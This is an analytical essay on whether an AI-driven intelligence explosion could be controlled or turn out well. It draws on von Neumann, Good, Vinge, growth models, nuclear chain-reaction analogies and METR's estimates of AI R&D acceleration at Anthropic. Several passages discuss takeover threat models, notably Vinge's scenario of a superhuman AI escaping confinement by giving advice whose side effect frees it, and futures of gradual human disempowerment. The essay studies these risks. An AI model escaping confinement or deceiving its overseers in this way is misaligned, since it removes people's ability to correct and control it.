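# Would a Runaway Technological Acceleration Be Controlled by Anyone, and Would It Turn Out Well?

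## The question and the argument behind it

A runaway technological acceleration is a hypothetical process in which technological progress keeps getting faster because its results speed up further progress. Small feedback loops of this kind are common. For example, engineers use computers to design better computers, then use those to design the next ones. The hypothesis is that beyond some threshold, the feedback becomes strong enough to sustain the acceleration by itself. Popular writers usually call this process the technological singularity. Most people who expect it think artificial intelligence (AI) will drive it, because research is intellectual work that a capable enough machine could do.

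People often conflate the question of whether anyone would control a runaway technological acceleration with the question of whether it would turn out well. It could turn out well without anyone controlling it, or badly under someone's control. To control the process, an identifiable agent, such as a company or a government, would have to see where it is going, choose among the possible outcomes, and enforce that choice in time. Steering is weaker than control, and means changing the direction or speed of the process, with or without a say over where it ends. A government that delays a dangerous weapon by five years has steered the process, even if nobody in the government can tell what will come after the delay.

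### The first statements

In 1955 *Fortune* magazine asked a group of prominent people to imagine America in 1980. The Free Press recounts that the series was called "The Fabulous Future" and that most contributors were optimistic. The mathematician John von Neumann, in *Can We Survive Technology?*, described a world in crisis. Since the eighteenth century, he wrote, industry had supplied more energy, better automatic controls and faster communications, and each of these made the other two more effective. Human reaction times and habits had not changed, so people mostly used the extra speed to do larger things in the same time, over a wider territory. The room to expand absorbed the tensions that came with growth, but by the middle of the twentieth century that room was running out. On this account, the crisis came from the relation of technology to geography and political organisation, and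 would have arisen without any accident or human error.

Von Neumann then argued that banning the dangerous technologies would fail. Useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that even military secrecy could separate them for perhaps only half a decade. Whoever broke a ban would also gain an advantage, so an authority would have to enforce it worldwide, and one strong enough to do so could exist only once the international problem was solved. He thought the most important reason was that prohibiting invention goes against the whole ethos of the industrial age, and he doubted that anything short of the feared disasters would change that ethos.

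He thought people could still influence the course of technology, though not control it, through "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He denied that progress had any "automatically safe channels", but guessed that the species would come through "after varying amounts of trouble". Some of his forecasts look poor now. He thought that within a few decades energy might be free and people would be intervening in the climate on a vast scale. His case against bans does not depend on these forecasts.

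The word "singularity" comes from Ulam's 1958 obituary of his friend of 25 years, *John von Neumann*, which briefly mentions a conversation about the accelerating pace of technology. In Ulam's paraphrase, the pace seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Later writers have relied heavily on this sentence, but it doesn't date the conversation, offer a mechanism, or mention intelligent machines or control. Ulam also recalled that von Neumann had wrongly thought another calamity extremely likely soon after the Second World War.

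The idea of machines that out-think people arose separately. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 warning that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient, for instance by switching off the power at strategic moments, they should feel "greatly humbled" as a species. Turing left open whether people could do that. The statistician I. J. Good described how such machines could lead to runaway acceleration. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good inferred that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

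Two terms now in use come from this passage. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. An intelligence explosion is the runaway acceleration that this loop might produce, with years of AI progress compressed into months or less. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers also describes the explosion as each generation of machines creating more intelligent machines. The loop does not guarantee an explosion, because the difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than the machines' ability to find them.

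Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is odd because Good was hoping to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, and anyone who could trust its advice would already have most of what the advice was supposed to provide. He still wanted it built soon, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also asked who he was to guess what principles later machines, designed by earlier ones, would follow. He therefore treated control as possible while giving up one part of it, the ability to see where the process is going.

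Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, asked in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993) whether people could avoid creating superhuman intelligence and, if not, whether they could guide events so as to survive. He saw four ways it might arrive: a single superhuman computer, a large network that "wakes up" together with its users, a very close link between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Once greater-than-human intelligence drove progress, he expected it to create still greater intelligence even faster, in a runaway "beyond any hope of control". He thought the event that set this off would probably surprise even the researchers responsible.

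Vinge argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understands the threat and fears it. Each advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. He then considered two ways to control a superhuman machine. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine such machines and safely use their results. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about half a minute of the captors' time, and within a few such years the prisoner could surely find some "helpful advice" whose side effect is to open the door. The other method was to build rules into the machine, like the laws that Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots.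 Vinge thought that rules strict enough to work would make the machine less able than an unrestricted one, and that competition would favour the unrestricted one.

The thought experiment about the house is less conclusive than he made it sound. It shows that speed helps a prisoner who wants to leave and who understands the captors well enough to fool them. It doesn't show that a machine would want to leave, and if it wouldn't, Drexler's proposal could still work. The point about competition is harder to answer, because it applies to any safeguard that puts its users at a disadvantage.

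Vinge also thought people could influence the outcome. He wrote that small things set off even the largest avalanche, and that "we have the freedom to establish initial conditions". He recommended more work on tools that amplify human intelligence, alongside research on AI, but admitted that, as with an avalanche, the right nudge may not be clear.

In this early literature, only Drexler (as Vinge reports him) plainly expected control. Good made it a condition. Von Neumann and Vinge did not expect it, but both left room for steering, at different times. Von Neumann relied on good day-to-day judgment throughout the acceleration, while Vinge's nudge has to come before the runaway begins. The difference goes back to the human reaction times that von Neumann treated as fixed. Day-to-day judgment is a sensible remedy while people still set the pace of events, but a superhuman intelligence would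 set that pace instead.

### The argument in four premises

None of these writers set out the full case for expecting neither control nor a good result, but a reader can assemble it from their pieces:

1. Accumulating technology can pass a threshold beyond which acceleration sustains itself.
2. Crossing the threshold needs no one's intention.
3. Once the acceleration is under way, no one has the means, the time and the motive to direct it.
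4. A process that no one directs has no particular reason to end in what people value.

If all four hold, people should not expect anyone to control the acceleration, and they should not expect a utopia by default. The argument still allows for a good outcome through luck or through something people do beforehand.

Sceptics of acceleration deny premise 1 because they think progress will meet diminishing returns or physical limits before it can feed itself. Vinge took this possibility seriously. In his scenario, engineers would fail to automate the design work that further hardware improvements require, performance curves would level off, and people would have very powerful machines that never "wake up". He thought that world would probably feel like a golden age, but that it would also be the end of progress. Von Neumann gives premise 1 less support than his reputation suggests. He described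 technologies that reinforce one another and expected the acceleration to continue, but he named no point after which it would sustain itself.

Premise 2 is that the threshold could be crossed without anyone guiding the process, through many separate choices that each made sense to whoever made them. Many people and companies may well intend to cross it, and the premise allows for that. It has few outright opponents, perhaps because it is easy to misread. An opponent could reply that only a huge and deliberate project would cross the threshold, in which case somebody could at least decline to start it.

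People who think the acceleration can be steered deny premise 3, so they have to identify some agent that has the means, the time and the motive to control it, all at once. The usual candidates are governments and the frontier developers, which are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Vinge argues that confinement and built-in rules are poor means, that the decisive events may take a month or two, or a day or two, and that competition weakens the motive to hold back. Much of the hope for means rests on alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Even if alignment succeeded, ten companies with ten obedient systems could race each other to a result that none of them chose.

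People who believe progress is benign can accept the first three premises and deny premise 4. The best-known example is the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects the acceleration and welcomes it. The usual argument for premise 4 is that an AI could harm people through indifference. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with the intelligence explosion, argued that an AI might put the scarce resources humans need to survive to other uses, and it saw the danger there rather than in stories of resentful robots. It also declined to forecast a good or bad result, because trying to intervene would be pointless if the outcome were predetermined. Premise 4 is similarly modest, since having no particular reason to end well is different from having a reason to end badly. Undirected processes do sometimes serve people. By von Neumann's account, the industrial revolution went tolerably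 for a century and a half with nobody in charge, helped by a safety factor that has since run out.

Present-day experts divide along similar lines. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sorted expert statements into three camps. Adherents of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over some or most human tasks without overturning the basic economic and geopolitical order, which in effect denies that the required threshold is coming. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" accept that AI could take over AI research and that progress would then compound. They deny premise 3 because they think whoever builds such a system first will be able to control it and use it to neutralise every rival. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" largely agree with them about the pace, but expect people to lose control and end up extinct or permanently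 disempowered, which is a much stronger claim than premise 4.

The fit is loose. Amadori and colleagues note that the boundaries are not sharp and that many experts hedge between categories. Their scheme also has no separate category for someone who expects a runaway acceleration that nobody directs and is optimistic about the result. That position may not have stood out because they were studying what these views imply for national and global security.

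### Why control and a good outcome are separate

A runaway acceleration could turn out well or badly whether or not people stay in control, although the dominance and extinction camps might leave the impression that control decides the outcome. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone controls the process** | A coalition of democracies gains a lasting lead in AI and uses it to protect a free and prosperous world. | One state gains the same lead and uses AI surveillance to make its totalitarian rule permanent. |
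| **No one controls the process** | Networks and tools that nobody planned as a whole make people far more capable, and the gains spread widely. | Competing organisations hand one function after another to AI systems, until people have lost power for good. |

Both examples of control draw on statements that Amadori and colleagues collected. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has written of an "eternal 1991" in which democracies keep the upper hand. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors have warned that AI-driven surveillance might support an unshakable totalitarian regime. The two futures require much the same technical success but differ in who has it and how they use it. An opponent who refutes premise 3 has therefore shown that somebody could choose the outcome, but must still argue that they would choose well.

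The uncontrolled but good future adapts Vinge's remarks on intelligence amplification. He thought it was already "proceeding very naturally", mostly without its developers recognising it, and he saw the anarchy of the early internet as a sign of its potential. This future adds the assumption that the gains spread widely, which is the part a believer in benign progress has to defend. The uncontrolled and bad future is a gradual version of the extinction doctrine. It involves no hostile takeover, and each step could look reasonable to the organisation that took it.

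A real future may not fit neatly into one cell of the table, because control comes in degrees and a world can be much better than today's while falling far short of what was possible. The future von Neumann hoped for, in which people muddle through with patience, flexibility and intelligence, would fall near the middle.

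## When technological progress becomes self-sustaining

Premise 1 is that acceleration can become self-sustaining. Testing it requires a narrower definition than "progress that keeps getting faster", because several ordinary kinds of growth look much the same for a while.

If an industry's capacity doubles every year, it grows exponentially. Each year's gain is larger than the last, but every doubling still takes a year, so growth can be very fast without running away. In a runaway acceleration, the doublings themselves get shorter. A one-off jump shortens one doubling, after which the old rate returns, and it can be hard to tell from the start of a runaway. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered why Anthropic's models had suddenly improved faster than the trend. Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals, or it might have enlarged its latest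 training run by an unusual amount, which it could not keep doing. AI tools might also have made its researchers so productive that a feedback loop had begun, though Todd doubted this.

Shorter doubling times don't prove that progress is self-sustaining, because growing outside inputs might be causing the acceleration. A company can speed up by hiring more researchers and buying more computers each year, but it will slow down again when the money runs out. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore call an acceleration self-sustaining only if AI capabilities would keep speeding up without any growth in human labour, computing power or other inputs from outside the loop. In their simplest model, this happens when a 1% improvement in the technology raises the speed of further improvement by more than 1%. If the speed rises by exactly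 1%, growth is steady and exponential, and if it rises by less, growth slows. They note that in traditional industries, from farming to semiconductors, the increase is well below 1%, so steady progress has taken an ever-growing research effort.

### The chain reaction as a model

People who write about an intelligence explosion often borrow vocabulary from nuclear physics. A nuclear reaction becomes critical when it can keep itself going. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", predicting in 2008 that an AI would become superintelligent within weeks "post-criticality".

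When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three neutrons. Some escape, some are absorbed by other materials, and some split more nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions each fission causes. If k is 0.9, 100 fissions lead to 90, then 81, and the reaction dies out. If k is 1, the reaction continues at a constant level. If k is 1.1, 100 fissions lead to 110, then 121, and the reaction grows until something changes k.

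A reaction below the threshold can still amplify whatever comes in from outside. Each fission that a stray neutron starts leads to 1/(1 − k) fissions in total, which is 2 if k is 0.5 and 10 if k is 0.9. The reaction stops when the supply of stray neutrons stops, however strong the amplification was.

Enrico Fermi's team crossed the threshold in Chicago on 2 December 1942, in a pile of graphite and uranium. They pulled out a neutron-absorbing control rod in steps. After each step the neutron count rose and levelled off, until the last step, when it kept rising. They had brought k to about 1.0006, and the reaction rate doubled roughly every two minutes until they put the rods back in, when the power had reached about half a watt.

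The doubling was this slow because a small minority of neutrons are released late. More than 99% leave the nucleus at once, and in a pile like Fermi's each generation of these prompt neutrons takes about a thousandth of a second. If all the neutrons had been prompt, a k of 1.0006 would have doubled the reaction in about a second. But about 0.65% of neutrons come from fragments that decay seconds or even a minute after the fission. Fermi's k was only 0.06% above 1, so the prompt neutrons could not sustain the reaction by themselves. Its growth depended on the delayed ones, which gave people time to move the rods. Had k risen above about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons alone would have sustained the reaction, and people would no longer have had that time.

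The multiplication factor k thus determines whether a reaction grows, while the time between generations strongly affects how quickly it grows. A self-sustaining process can be slow enough to regulate, so premise 1 doesn't by itself establish premise 3, that no one could direct the process. In a reactor, k depends on a physical arrangement that engineers can measure and adjust. The analogy with research is imperfect because the equivalent of k in research changes as the technology improves, since discoveries may become harder to find or the tools for finding them may get better.

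### The growth law

A simple equation describes this kind of feedback. Let g be the growth rate of a technology, and suppose that every 1% improvement in the technology changes g by φ%. Since the technology improves at the rate g, the growth rate changes at the rate

dg/dt = φg².

If g starts at g0, the solution is

g(t) = g0/(1 − φ·g0·t).

When φ is zero, g stays constant and growth is exponential. When φ is negative, the denominator keeps growing and g falls towards zero. When φ is positive, the denominator shrinks towards zero and g rises without limit. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, φ is the response to a 1% improvement, minus 1.

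Suppose φ·g0 is 0.6 a year. After 1.5 years the denominator is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so progress is ten times faster than at the start. The table compares this with the case where φ·g0 is −0.6 a year.

| Time since the start | Pace if φ·g0 = 0.6 a year | Pace if φ·g0 = −0.6 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 1 | 1 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 0.77 |
| 12 months | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| 15 months | 4 | 0.57 |
| 18 months | 10 | 0.53 |
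| 19 months | 20 | 0.51 |

Most of the speed-up comes at the end. After a year the pace is only two and a half times its starting level, which an observer might attribute to an unusually good year. Six months later it is ten times the starting level. The two columns differ only because φ has a different sign in each.

For AI research, the sign of φ depends on the returns to research effort, r. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) models the quality of AI software, A, with the equation dA/dt = A^(1−β)·E^λ. Here E is the effective amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI systems do all the research, better software means more or better researchers, so the model makes E proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β),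 so φ = λ − β. Since r = λ/β, this is the same as φ = β(r − 1). If β is positive, φ is positive when r is above 1 and negative when r is below 1. While people still do part of the work, E no longer grows in step with A, and r alone does not determine the sign of φ.

The formula is at best a guide to how a runaway might begin, because it has to fail before the growth rate reaches infinity. In the worked case, it gives infinite growth after 20 months, two months after progress becomes ten times faster. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and that hardware can only run so fast. They also expect r to fall below 1 eventually, as AI approaches computational and physical limits. Economists have checked equations of this kind mainly against growth of a few percent a year, so nobody knows how well they describe growth many times faster.

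### The evidence from economic history

Some economists have looked for a positive φ in human history. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Michael Kremer (1993) assumed that more people have more ideas and that better technology lets the land feed more people. Together, these assumptions imply that a population's growth rate should rise in proportion to its size, which is the growth law with φ equal to 1. Using population estimates from one million BC to 1990, Kremer found that larger populations had grown faster for most of that time. He also compared regions that lost contact when the seas rose at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, those that had started with more land, and so presumably with more people, had more advanced technology. The Old World ranked first and Tasmania was near the bottom.

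*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) instead describes much the same history as a series of steady exponential phases, with hunting followed by farming and then by industry. The world economy grew roughly a hundred times faster in each phase than in the one before. On this account, growth accelerated only during the transitions between phases. Hanson tentatively suggested that another phase might begin within a century, with an economy that doubles in days or weeks.

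David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a growth equation with random shocks to estimates of gross world product since 10,000 BC. His central estimate was that output would become infinite around 2047. He did not take that date literally, and growth since about 1970 had been slower than his model predicted.

Ben Garfinkel's criticism applies to both Kremer and Roodman. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he argued that most figures for population and output before the modern era are little better than guesses, so a smooth curve through them may reflect the guesswork. The data for recent centuries are better, and a single change in the growth rate around the Industrial Revolution can explain them without assuming a law that has held for ten thousand years.

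Garfinkel's objection weakens the case for a law of history, but larger populations may well produce more ideas even if nobody can trace the effect back to the Stone Age. The feedback Kremer described between population and ideas stopped working in the twentieth century because richer families had fewer children. People who expect an intelligence explosion think AI could restore it, since a company can add a digital researcher by copying an existing one, without waiting twenty years for a child to grow up. We can't confirm this from the historical record, which includes no digital researchers.

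### How automated research could feed itself

Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, treat recursive self-improvement as growth in the research workforce, since better AI systems in effect add researchers. They focus on software because a company can deploy an improved AI system almost at once, while new chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

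The AI workforce could be very large from the start. OpenAI alone can generate around 10 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) a day. In one set of research tasks, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would provide 20 million researcher-days of work every day. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people who now do such research at frontier developers. The calculation assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's, which may be optimistic. It also doesn't estimate how much these researchers would discover, and extra researchers matter less if each discovery is harder than the last.

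*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, 2025) provides the main evidence on diminishing returns. It compares the growth of research effort in three branches of AI with the progress that followed, measuring effort by the number of people publishing in each branch. Chan and colleagues report that its central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, which would be high enough for acceleration after full automation. Averaging across the three branches gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so φ is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as recent estimates suggest, progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. In this case φ·g0 is about 0.63 a year, close to the worked case above.

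The uncertainty matters more here than the central estimates. The 90% credible intervals, which probably contain the true value, are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21 for the three branches. The data for the first two branches are therefore compatible with progress that fades. If r were 0.73 and β stayed at 1.01, the pace would fall to a little over half its starting level in a year and a half.

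The estimates themselves are also uncertain. Computing power grew quickly over the same years, so some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill credited to research may have come from larger computers, which would make their r too high. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which would make r too low. Counting authors can make r too high or too low, depending on who is counted as part of a field. How much research labour better software adds is also partly a guess. A more efficient program lets a company run more copies of the same researcher, but it is unclear how many average researchers equal one brilliant one.

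Ho and Whitfill therefore give some evidence that r is above 1, but not enough to rely on. Even if r were measured to be above 1, a runaway might not follow, because the simple model leaves out several other things that could slow research.

### Other brakes on acceleration

**Computing power.** AI researchers test ideas by running experiments, which use the same scarce chips as training. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who found that a runaway through software alone is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms do not help in that case, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow this way. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, but small tests may miss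 methods that work only in large models.

More chips would ease the shortage. Cunningham and colleagues add a loop in which better AI earns more revenue and the revenue pays for more chips, which then produce better AI. If this loop is strong enough, progress could sustain itself even though software research alone could not sustain it. This progress would be slower, since it requires factories and power stations, and it would depend on customers finding the improvements worth paying for.

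**Data.** Models have learned mostly from internet text, and Chan and colleagues report that the supply of this text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of AI progress. Developers have partly replaced it in mathematics and programming, where a model can attempt problems and a program can check the results. AI research offers similar feedback, because an AI system can change a training method and measure the effect. In biology, feedback comes from experiments that are slower and more expensive, and their results are less clear. A shortage of data might therefore limit AI's usefulness in other fields without stopping the loop in which AI helps improve AI.

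Cunningham and colleagues show that progress can go through a "growth spurt", in which it meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration for a while and then stalls. This can happen when AI can improve only one of two necessary processes whose computing requirements add up. Even if AI cuts that process's requirement by a factor of a thousand, the total can't fall below what the other process needs. Low ceilings on improvement have the same effect. For example, if a program already uses half of what a chip can do, further work can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, and less with harder questions such as designing a new kind of model.

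How long a growth spurt lasts depends on how soon AI can take over the tasks not yet automated. According to Chan and colleagues, theoretical work by Tom Davidson and others shows that explosive growth remains possible if the automation of both software and hardware research advances fast enough. They acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks will be hardest to automate or how much those tasks matter. Even if an acceleration must eventually stall, it could still do harm, because a long growth spurt could change the world considerably before it ended.

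Training a large model can take three months or more, and adding workers does not divide the wait. These training runs slow the process somewhat as delayed neutrons slow a reactor's chain reaction. Even if each generation of AI more than replaces itself, the process can move no faster than the generations do. Legal waiting periods between rounds of self-improvement would deliberately slow it in the same way. Training delays would no longer offer this protection if AI systems could improve enough between runs to sustain the acceleration, as a reactor does on prompt neutrons alone. Chan and colleagues mention that developers can improve the same model repeatedly after its initial training, but say it is unclear how far this can go.

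Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, has tried to calculate how much intelligence can reduce trial and error. In his model, a more intelligent researcher chooses better hypotheses to test, but every test takes the same time regardless of who chooses it. If a researcher deliberately picks a good hypothesis with probability s and otherwise picks at random from a pool in which a share p is good, the chance of success per test is s + (1 − s)p. As good hypotheses become rarer, p approaches zero and the ratio of two researchers' success rates approaches the ratio of their values of s. A researcher who always picks a good hypothesis (s = 1) can therefore be at most ten times as fast as one with s = 0.1.

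Luuk also ran simulations in which a physical test took 100 times as long as a digital one. The perfect chooser made every available discovery in about 9 units of time in the digital setting and about 900 in the physical one. Its choices eliminated nearly all the wasted tests but didn't shorten the useful ones.

Luuk's limits follow largely from how he set up the model. Its researchers test hypotheses one at a time and cannot invent faster tests, although scientists often make progress by inventing them. A very capable AI might run many tests in parallel or replace some of them with calculations. Luuk also exempts purely digital fields from much of his conclusion, an important exception because AI research is mostly digital. His argument is stronger against the idea that superintelligent machines would transform medicine or manufacturing within days.

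Premise 1 is about technology as a whole, so it matters whether an acceleration would spread beyond AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that humanity's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's total cognitive labour grows more than 500 times faster than humanity's. They expect overall research effort to grow much faster once the amount of AI labour rivals the amount of human labour. But they expect the speed-up to be uneven, with mathematics and computer science far ahead of drug development and particle physics. Cunningham and colleagues describe a possible "narrow" acceleration, in which AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms but not at most economically valuable work. An intelligence explosion could then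 begin inside a few companies while technology elsewhere advanced at closer to its ordinary pace.

### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

The estimates of r apply to a future in which AI does all the research. To see whether the loop already sustains itself, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities: the return to research (measured as the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort), the effect of AI capabilities on research effort, and the effect of better algorithms on AI capabilities. If the product is above 1, the acceleration is self-sustaining.

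Cunningham and colleagues measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. By their calculation, progress would sustain itself only if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest that the figure has been about 9%, or 60% of what is needed, since companies introduced coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision. Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the inputs are weak. For example, estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows range from about threefold to tenfold a year. They also see ample evidence that the 9% figure has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

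The best evidence on the actual pace concerns a single company, Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

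Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because the company tunes its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the speed-up is much clearer when the comparison includes models Anthropic has not released. Outsiders who followed only the public models could reasonably have concluded that little had changed.

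METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this estimate very uncertain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That is much larger than the doubling in the pace of progress. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, or they may finish their tasks quickly and then wait for experiments and computing time. METR nevertheless found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress.

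Mowshowitz takes the report as a sign that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. The doubling supports the view that AI now speeds up AI research, but it doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold. A loop with 60% of the necessary strength resembles a pile with a k of 0.6. In the simplest version of the model, once the feedback had taken full effect, it would multiply the growth from outside inputs by 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, and the pace would then level off. Anthropic's outside inputs have also kept growing, so the doubling does not meet the requirement of holding them fixed. The growth law would produce the same doubling in a year if φ·g0 were 0.5, but much faster progress would follow. A single measured doubling cannot distinguish these cases. Later measurements could, by showing whether the pace keeps rising when staff and computing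 power do not grow faster than before.

METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. The threshold is a prompt for caution, and models can cross it well before acceleration becomes self-sustaining.

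Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that even people who had seen it were unsure how to interpret it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. Fermi's team, by contrast, measured the pile as they built it and could predict roughly when it would become critical. A comparable forecast for AI would require figures that Cunningham and colleagues have asked developers to publish, including how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. They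 found no public data on the last of these.

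## Whether progress can escalate without anyone choosing it

Fermi's team made their pile critical on purpose and knew within minutes that they had succeeded. Premise 2 is that technology as a whole could cross its threshold without anyone deciding that it should. Writers often call such a crossing an accident, but the word has quite different meanings, and the premise is more plausible on some than on others.

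### Three senses of "accidental"

People call a result accidental in three senses. It is unforeseen if nobody expected it. It is unguided if everyone intended their own step but nobody intended the combined result, as when thousands of drivers choose the fastest road and together cause a traffic jam. It is reckless if someone knew of the risk and took it anyway. A driver who speeds through a village doesn't mean to hit anyone, but few courts would treat the crash as mere bad luck. One event can be accidental in more than one of these senses.

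Nobody foresaw or guided the Industrial Revolution. Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine of 1712 to pump water out of mines. Engines like his made coal cheaper to dig, cheaper coal made iron and steam power cheaper, and engineers used both to build better engines. None of these people was trying to found an industrial economy. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's improved engine went into commercial use, and still assumed that a country would one day acquire all the riches its soil and situation allowed and then stop growing. *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute paper by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, says that people at the time could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. Recklessness played little part. Mill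 owners knew that their machines maimed workers, but nobody calculated how far burning coal might warm the planet until Svante Arrhenius did in 1896. A great acceleration can therefore begin without anyone intending it, although this one took generations.

Nuclear fission began in much the same way. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons, expecting to find elements close to uranium in weight. They found barium, which is little more than half as heavy, and the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split. Leo Szilard, who had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, urged physicists outside Germany to keep their measurements of the released neutrons secret, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published theirs in the spring of 1939. Laboratories normally publish what they find, and several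 governments learned from these routine publications that a bomb might be possible.

Building the bomb itself was a deliberate choice. The United States spent about two billion dollars on it and employed more than 100,000 people. Franklin Roosevelt could have declined to start, as an opponent of premise 2 might point out, but he acted on a warning that Germany might build one first. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the risk that a bomb could set the atmosphere alight. His colleagues' calculations made this look all but impossible, and the test went ahead in July 1945. By then Germany had surrendered without coming close to a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had left the project in late 1944, when he learned there was no German bomb to prevent, and the work continued without him.

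Frontier developers that openly aim to automate their own research can't claim that the result was unforeseen, since Good and Vinge described it decades ago, or that they didn't know about the danger. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, recalled that as a child he was afraid of shapes in his dark bedroom until he turned on the light and saw a pile of clothes or a lampshade. He said people in 2025 were like that child, except that the light now showed real creatures, meaning AI systems, which Anthropic continued to build after his warning.

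The escalation would still be partly accidental, because each company decides only what it will build, not how fast the industry moves or where the combined effort leads. If there is a threshold at which the loop begins to sustain itself, a company could also pass it without noticing. METR's figures for Anthropic do not settle whether this has already happened, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to take over AI development gradually, with no single moment at which recursive self-improvement arrives.

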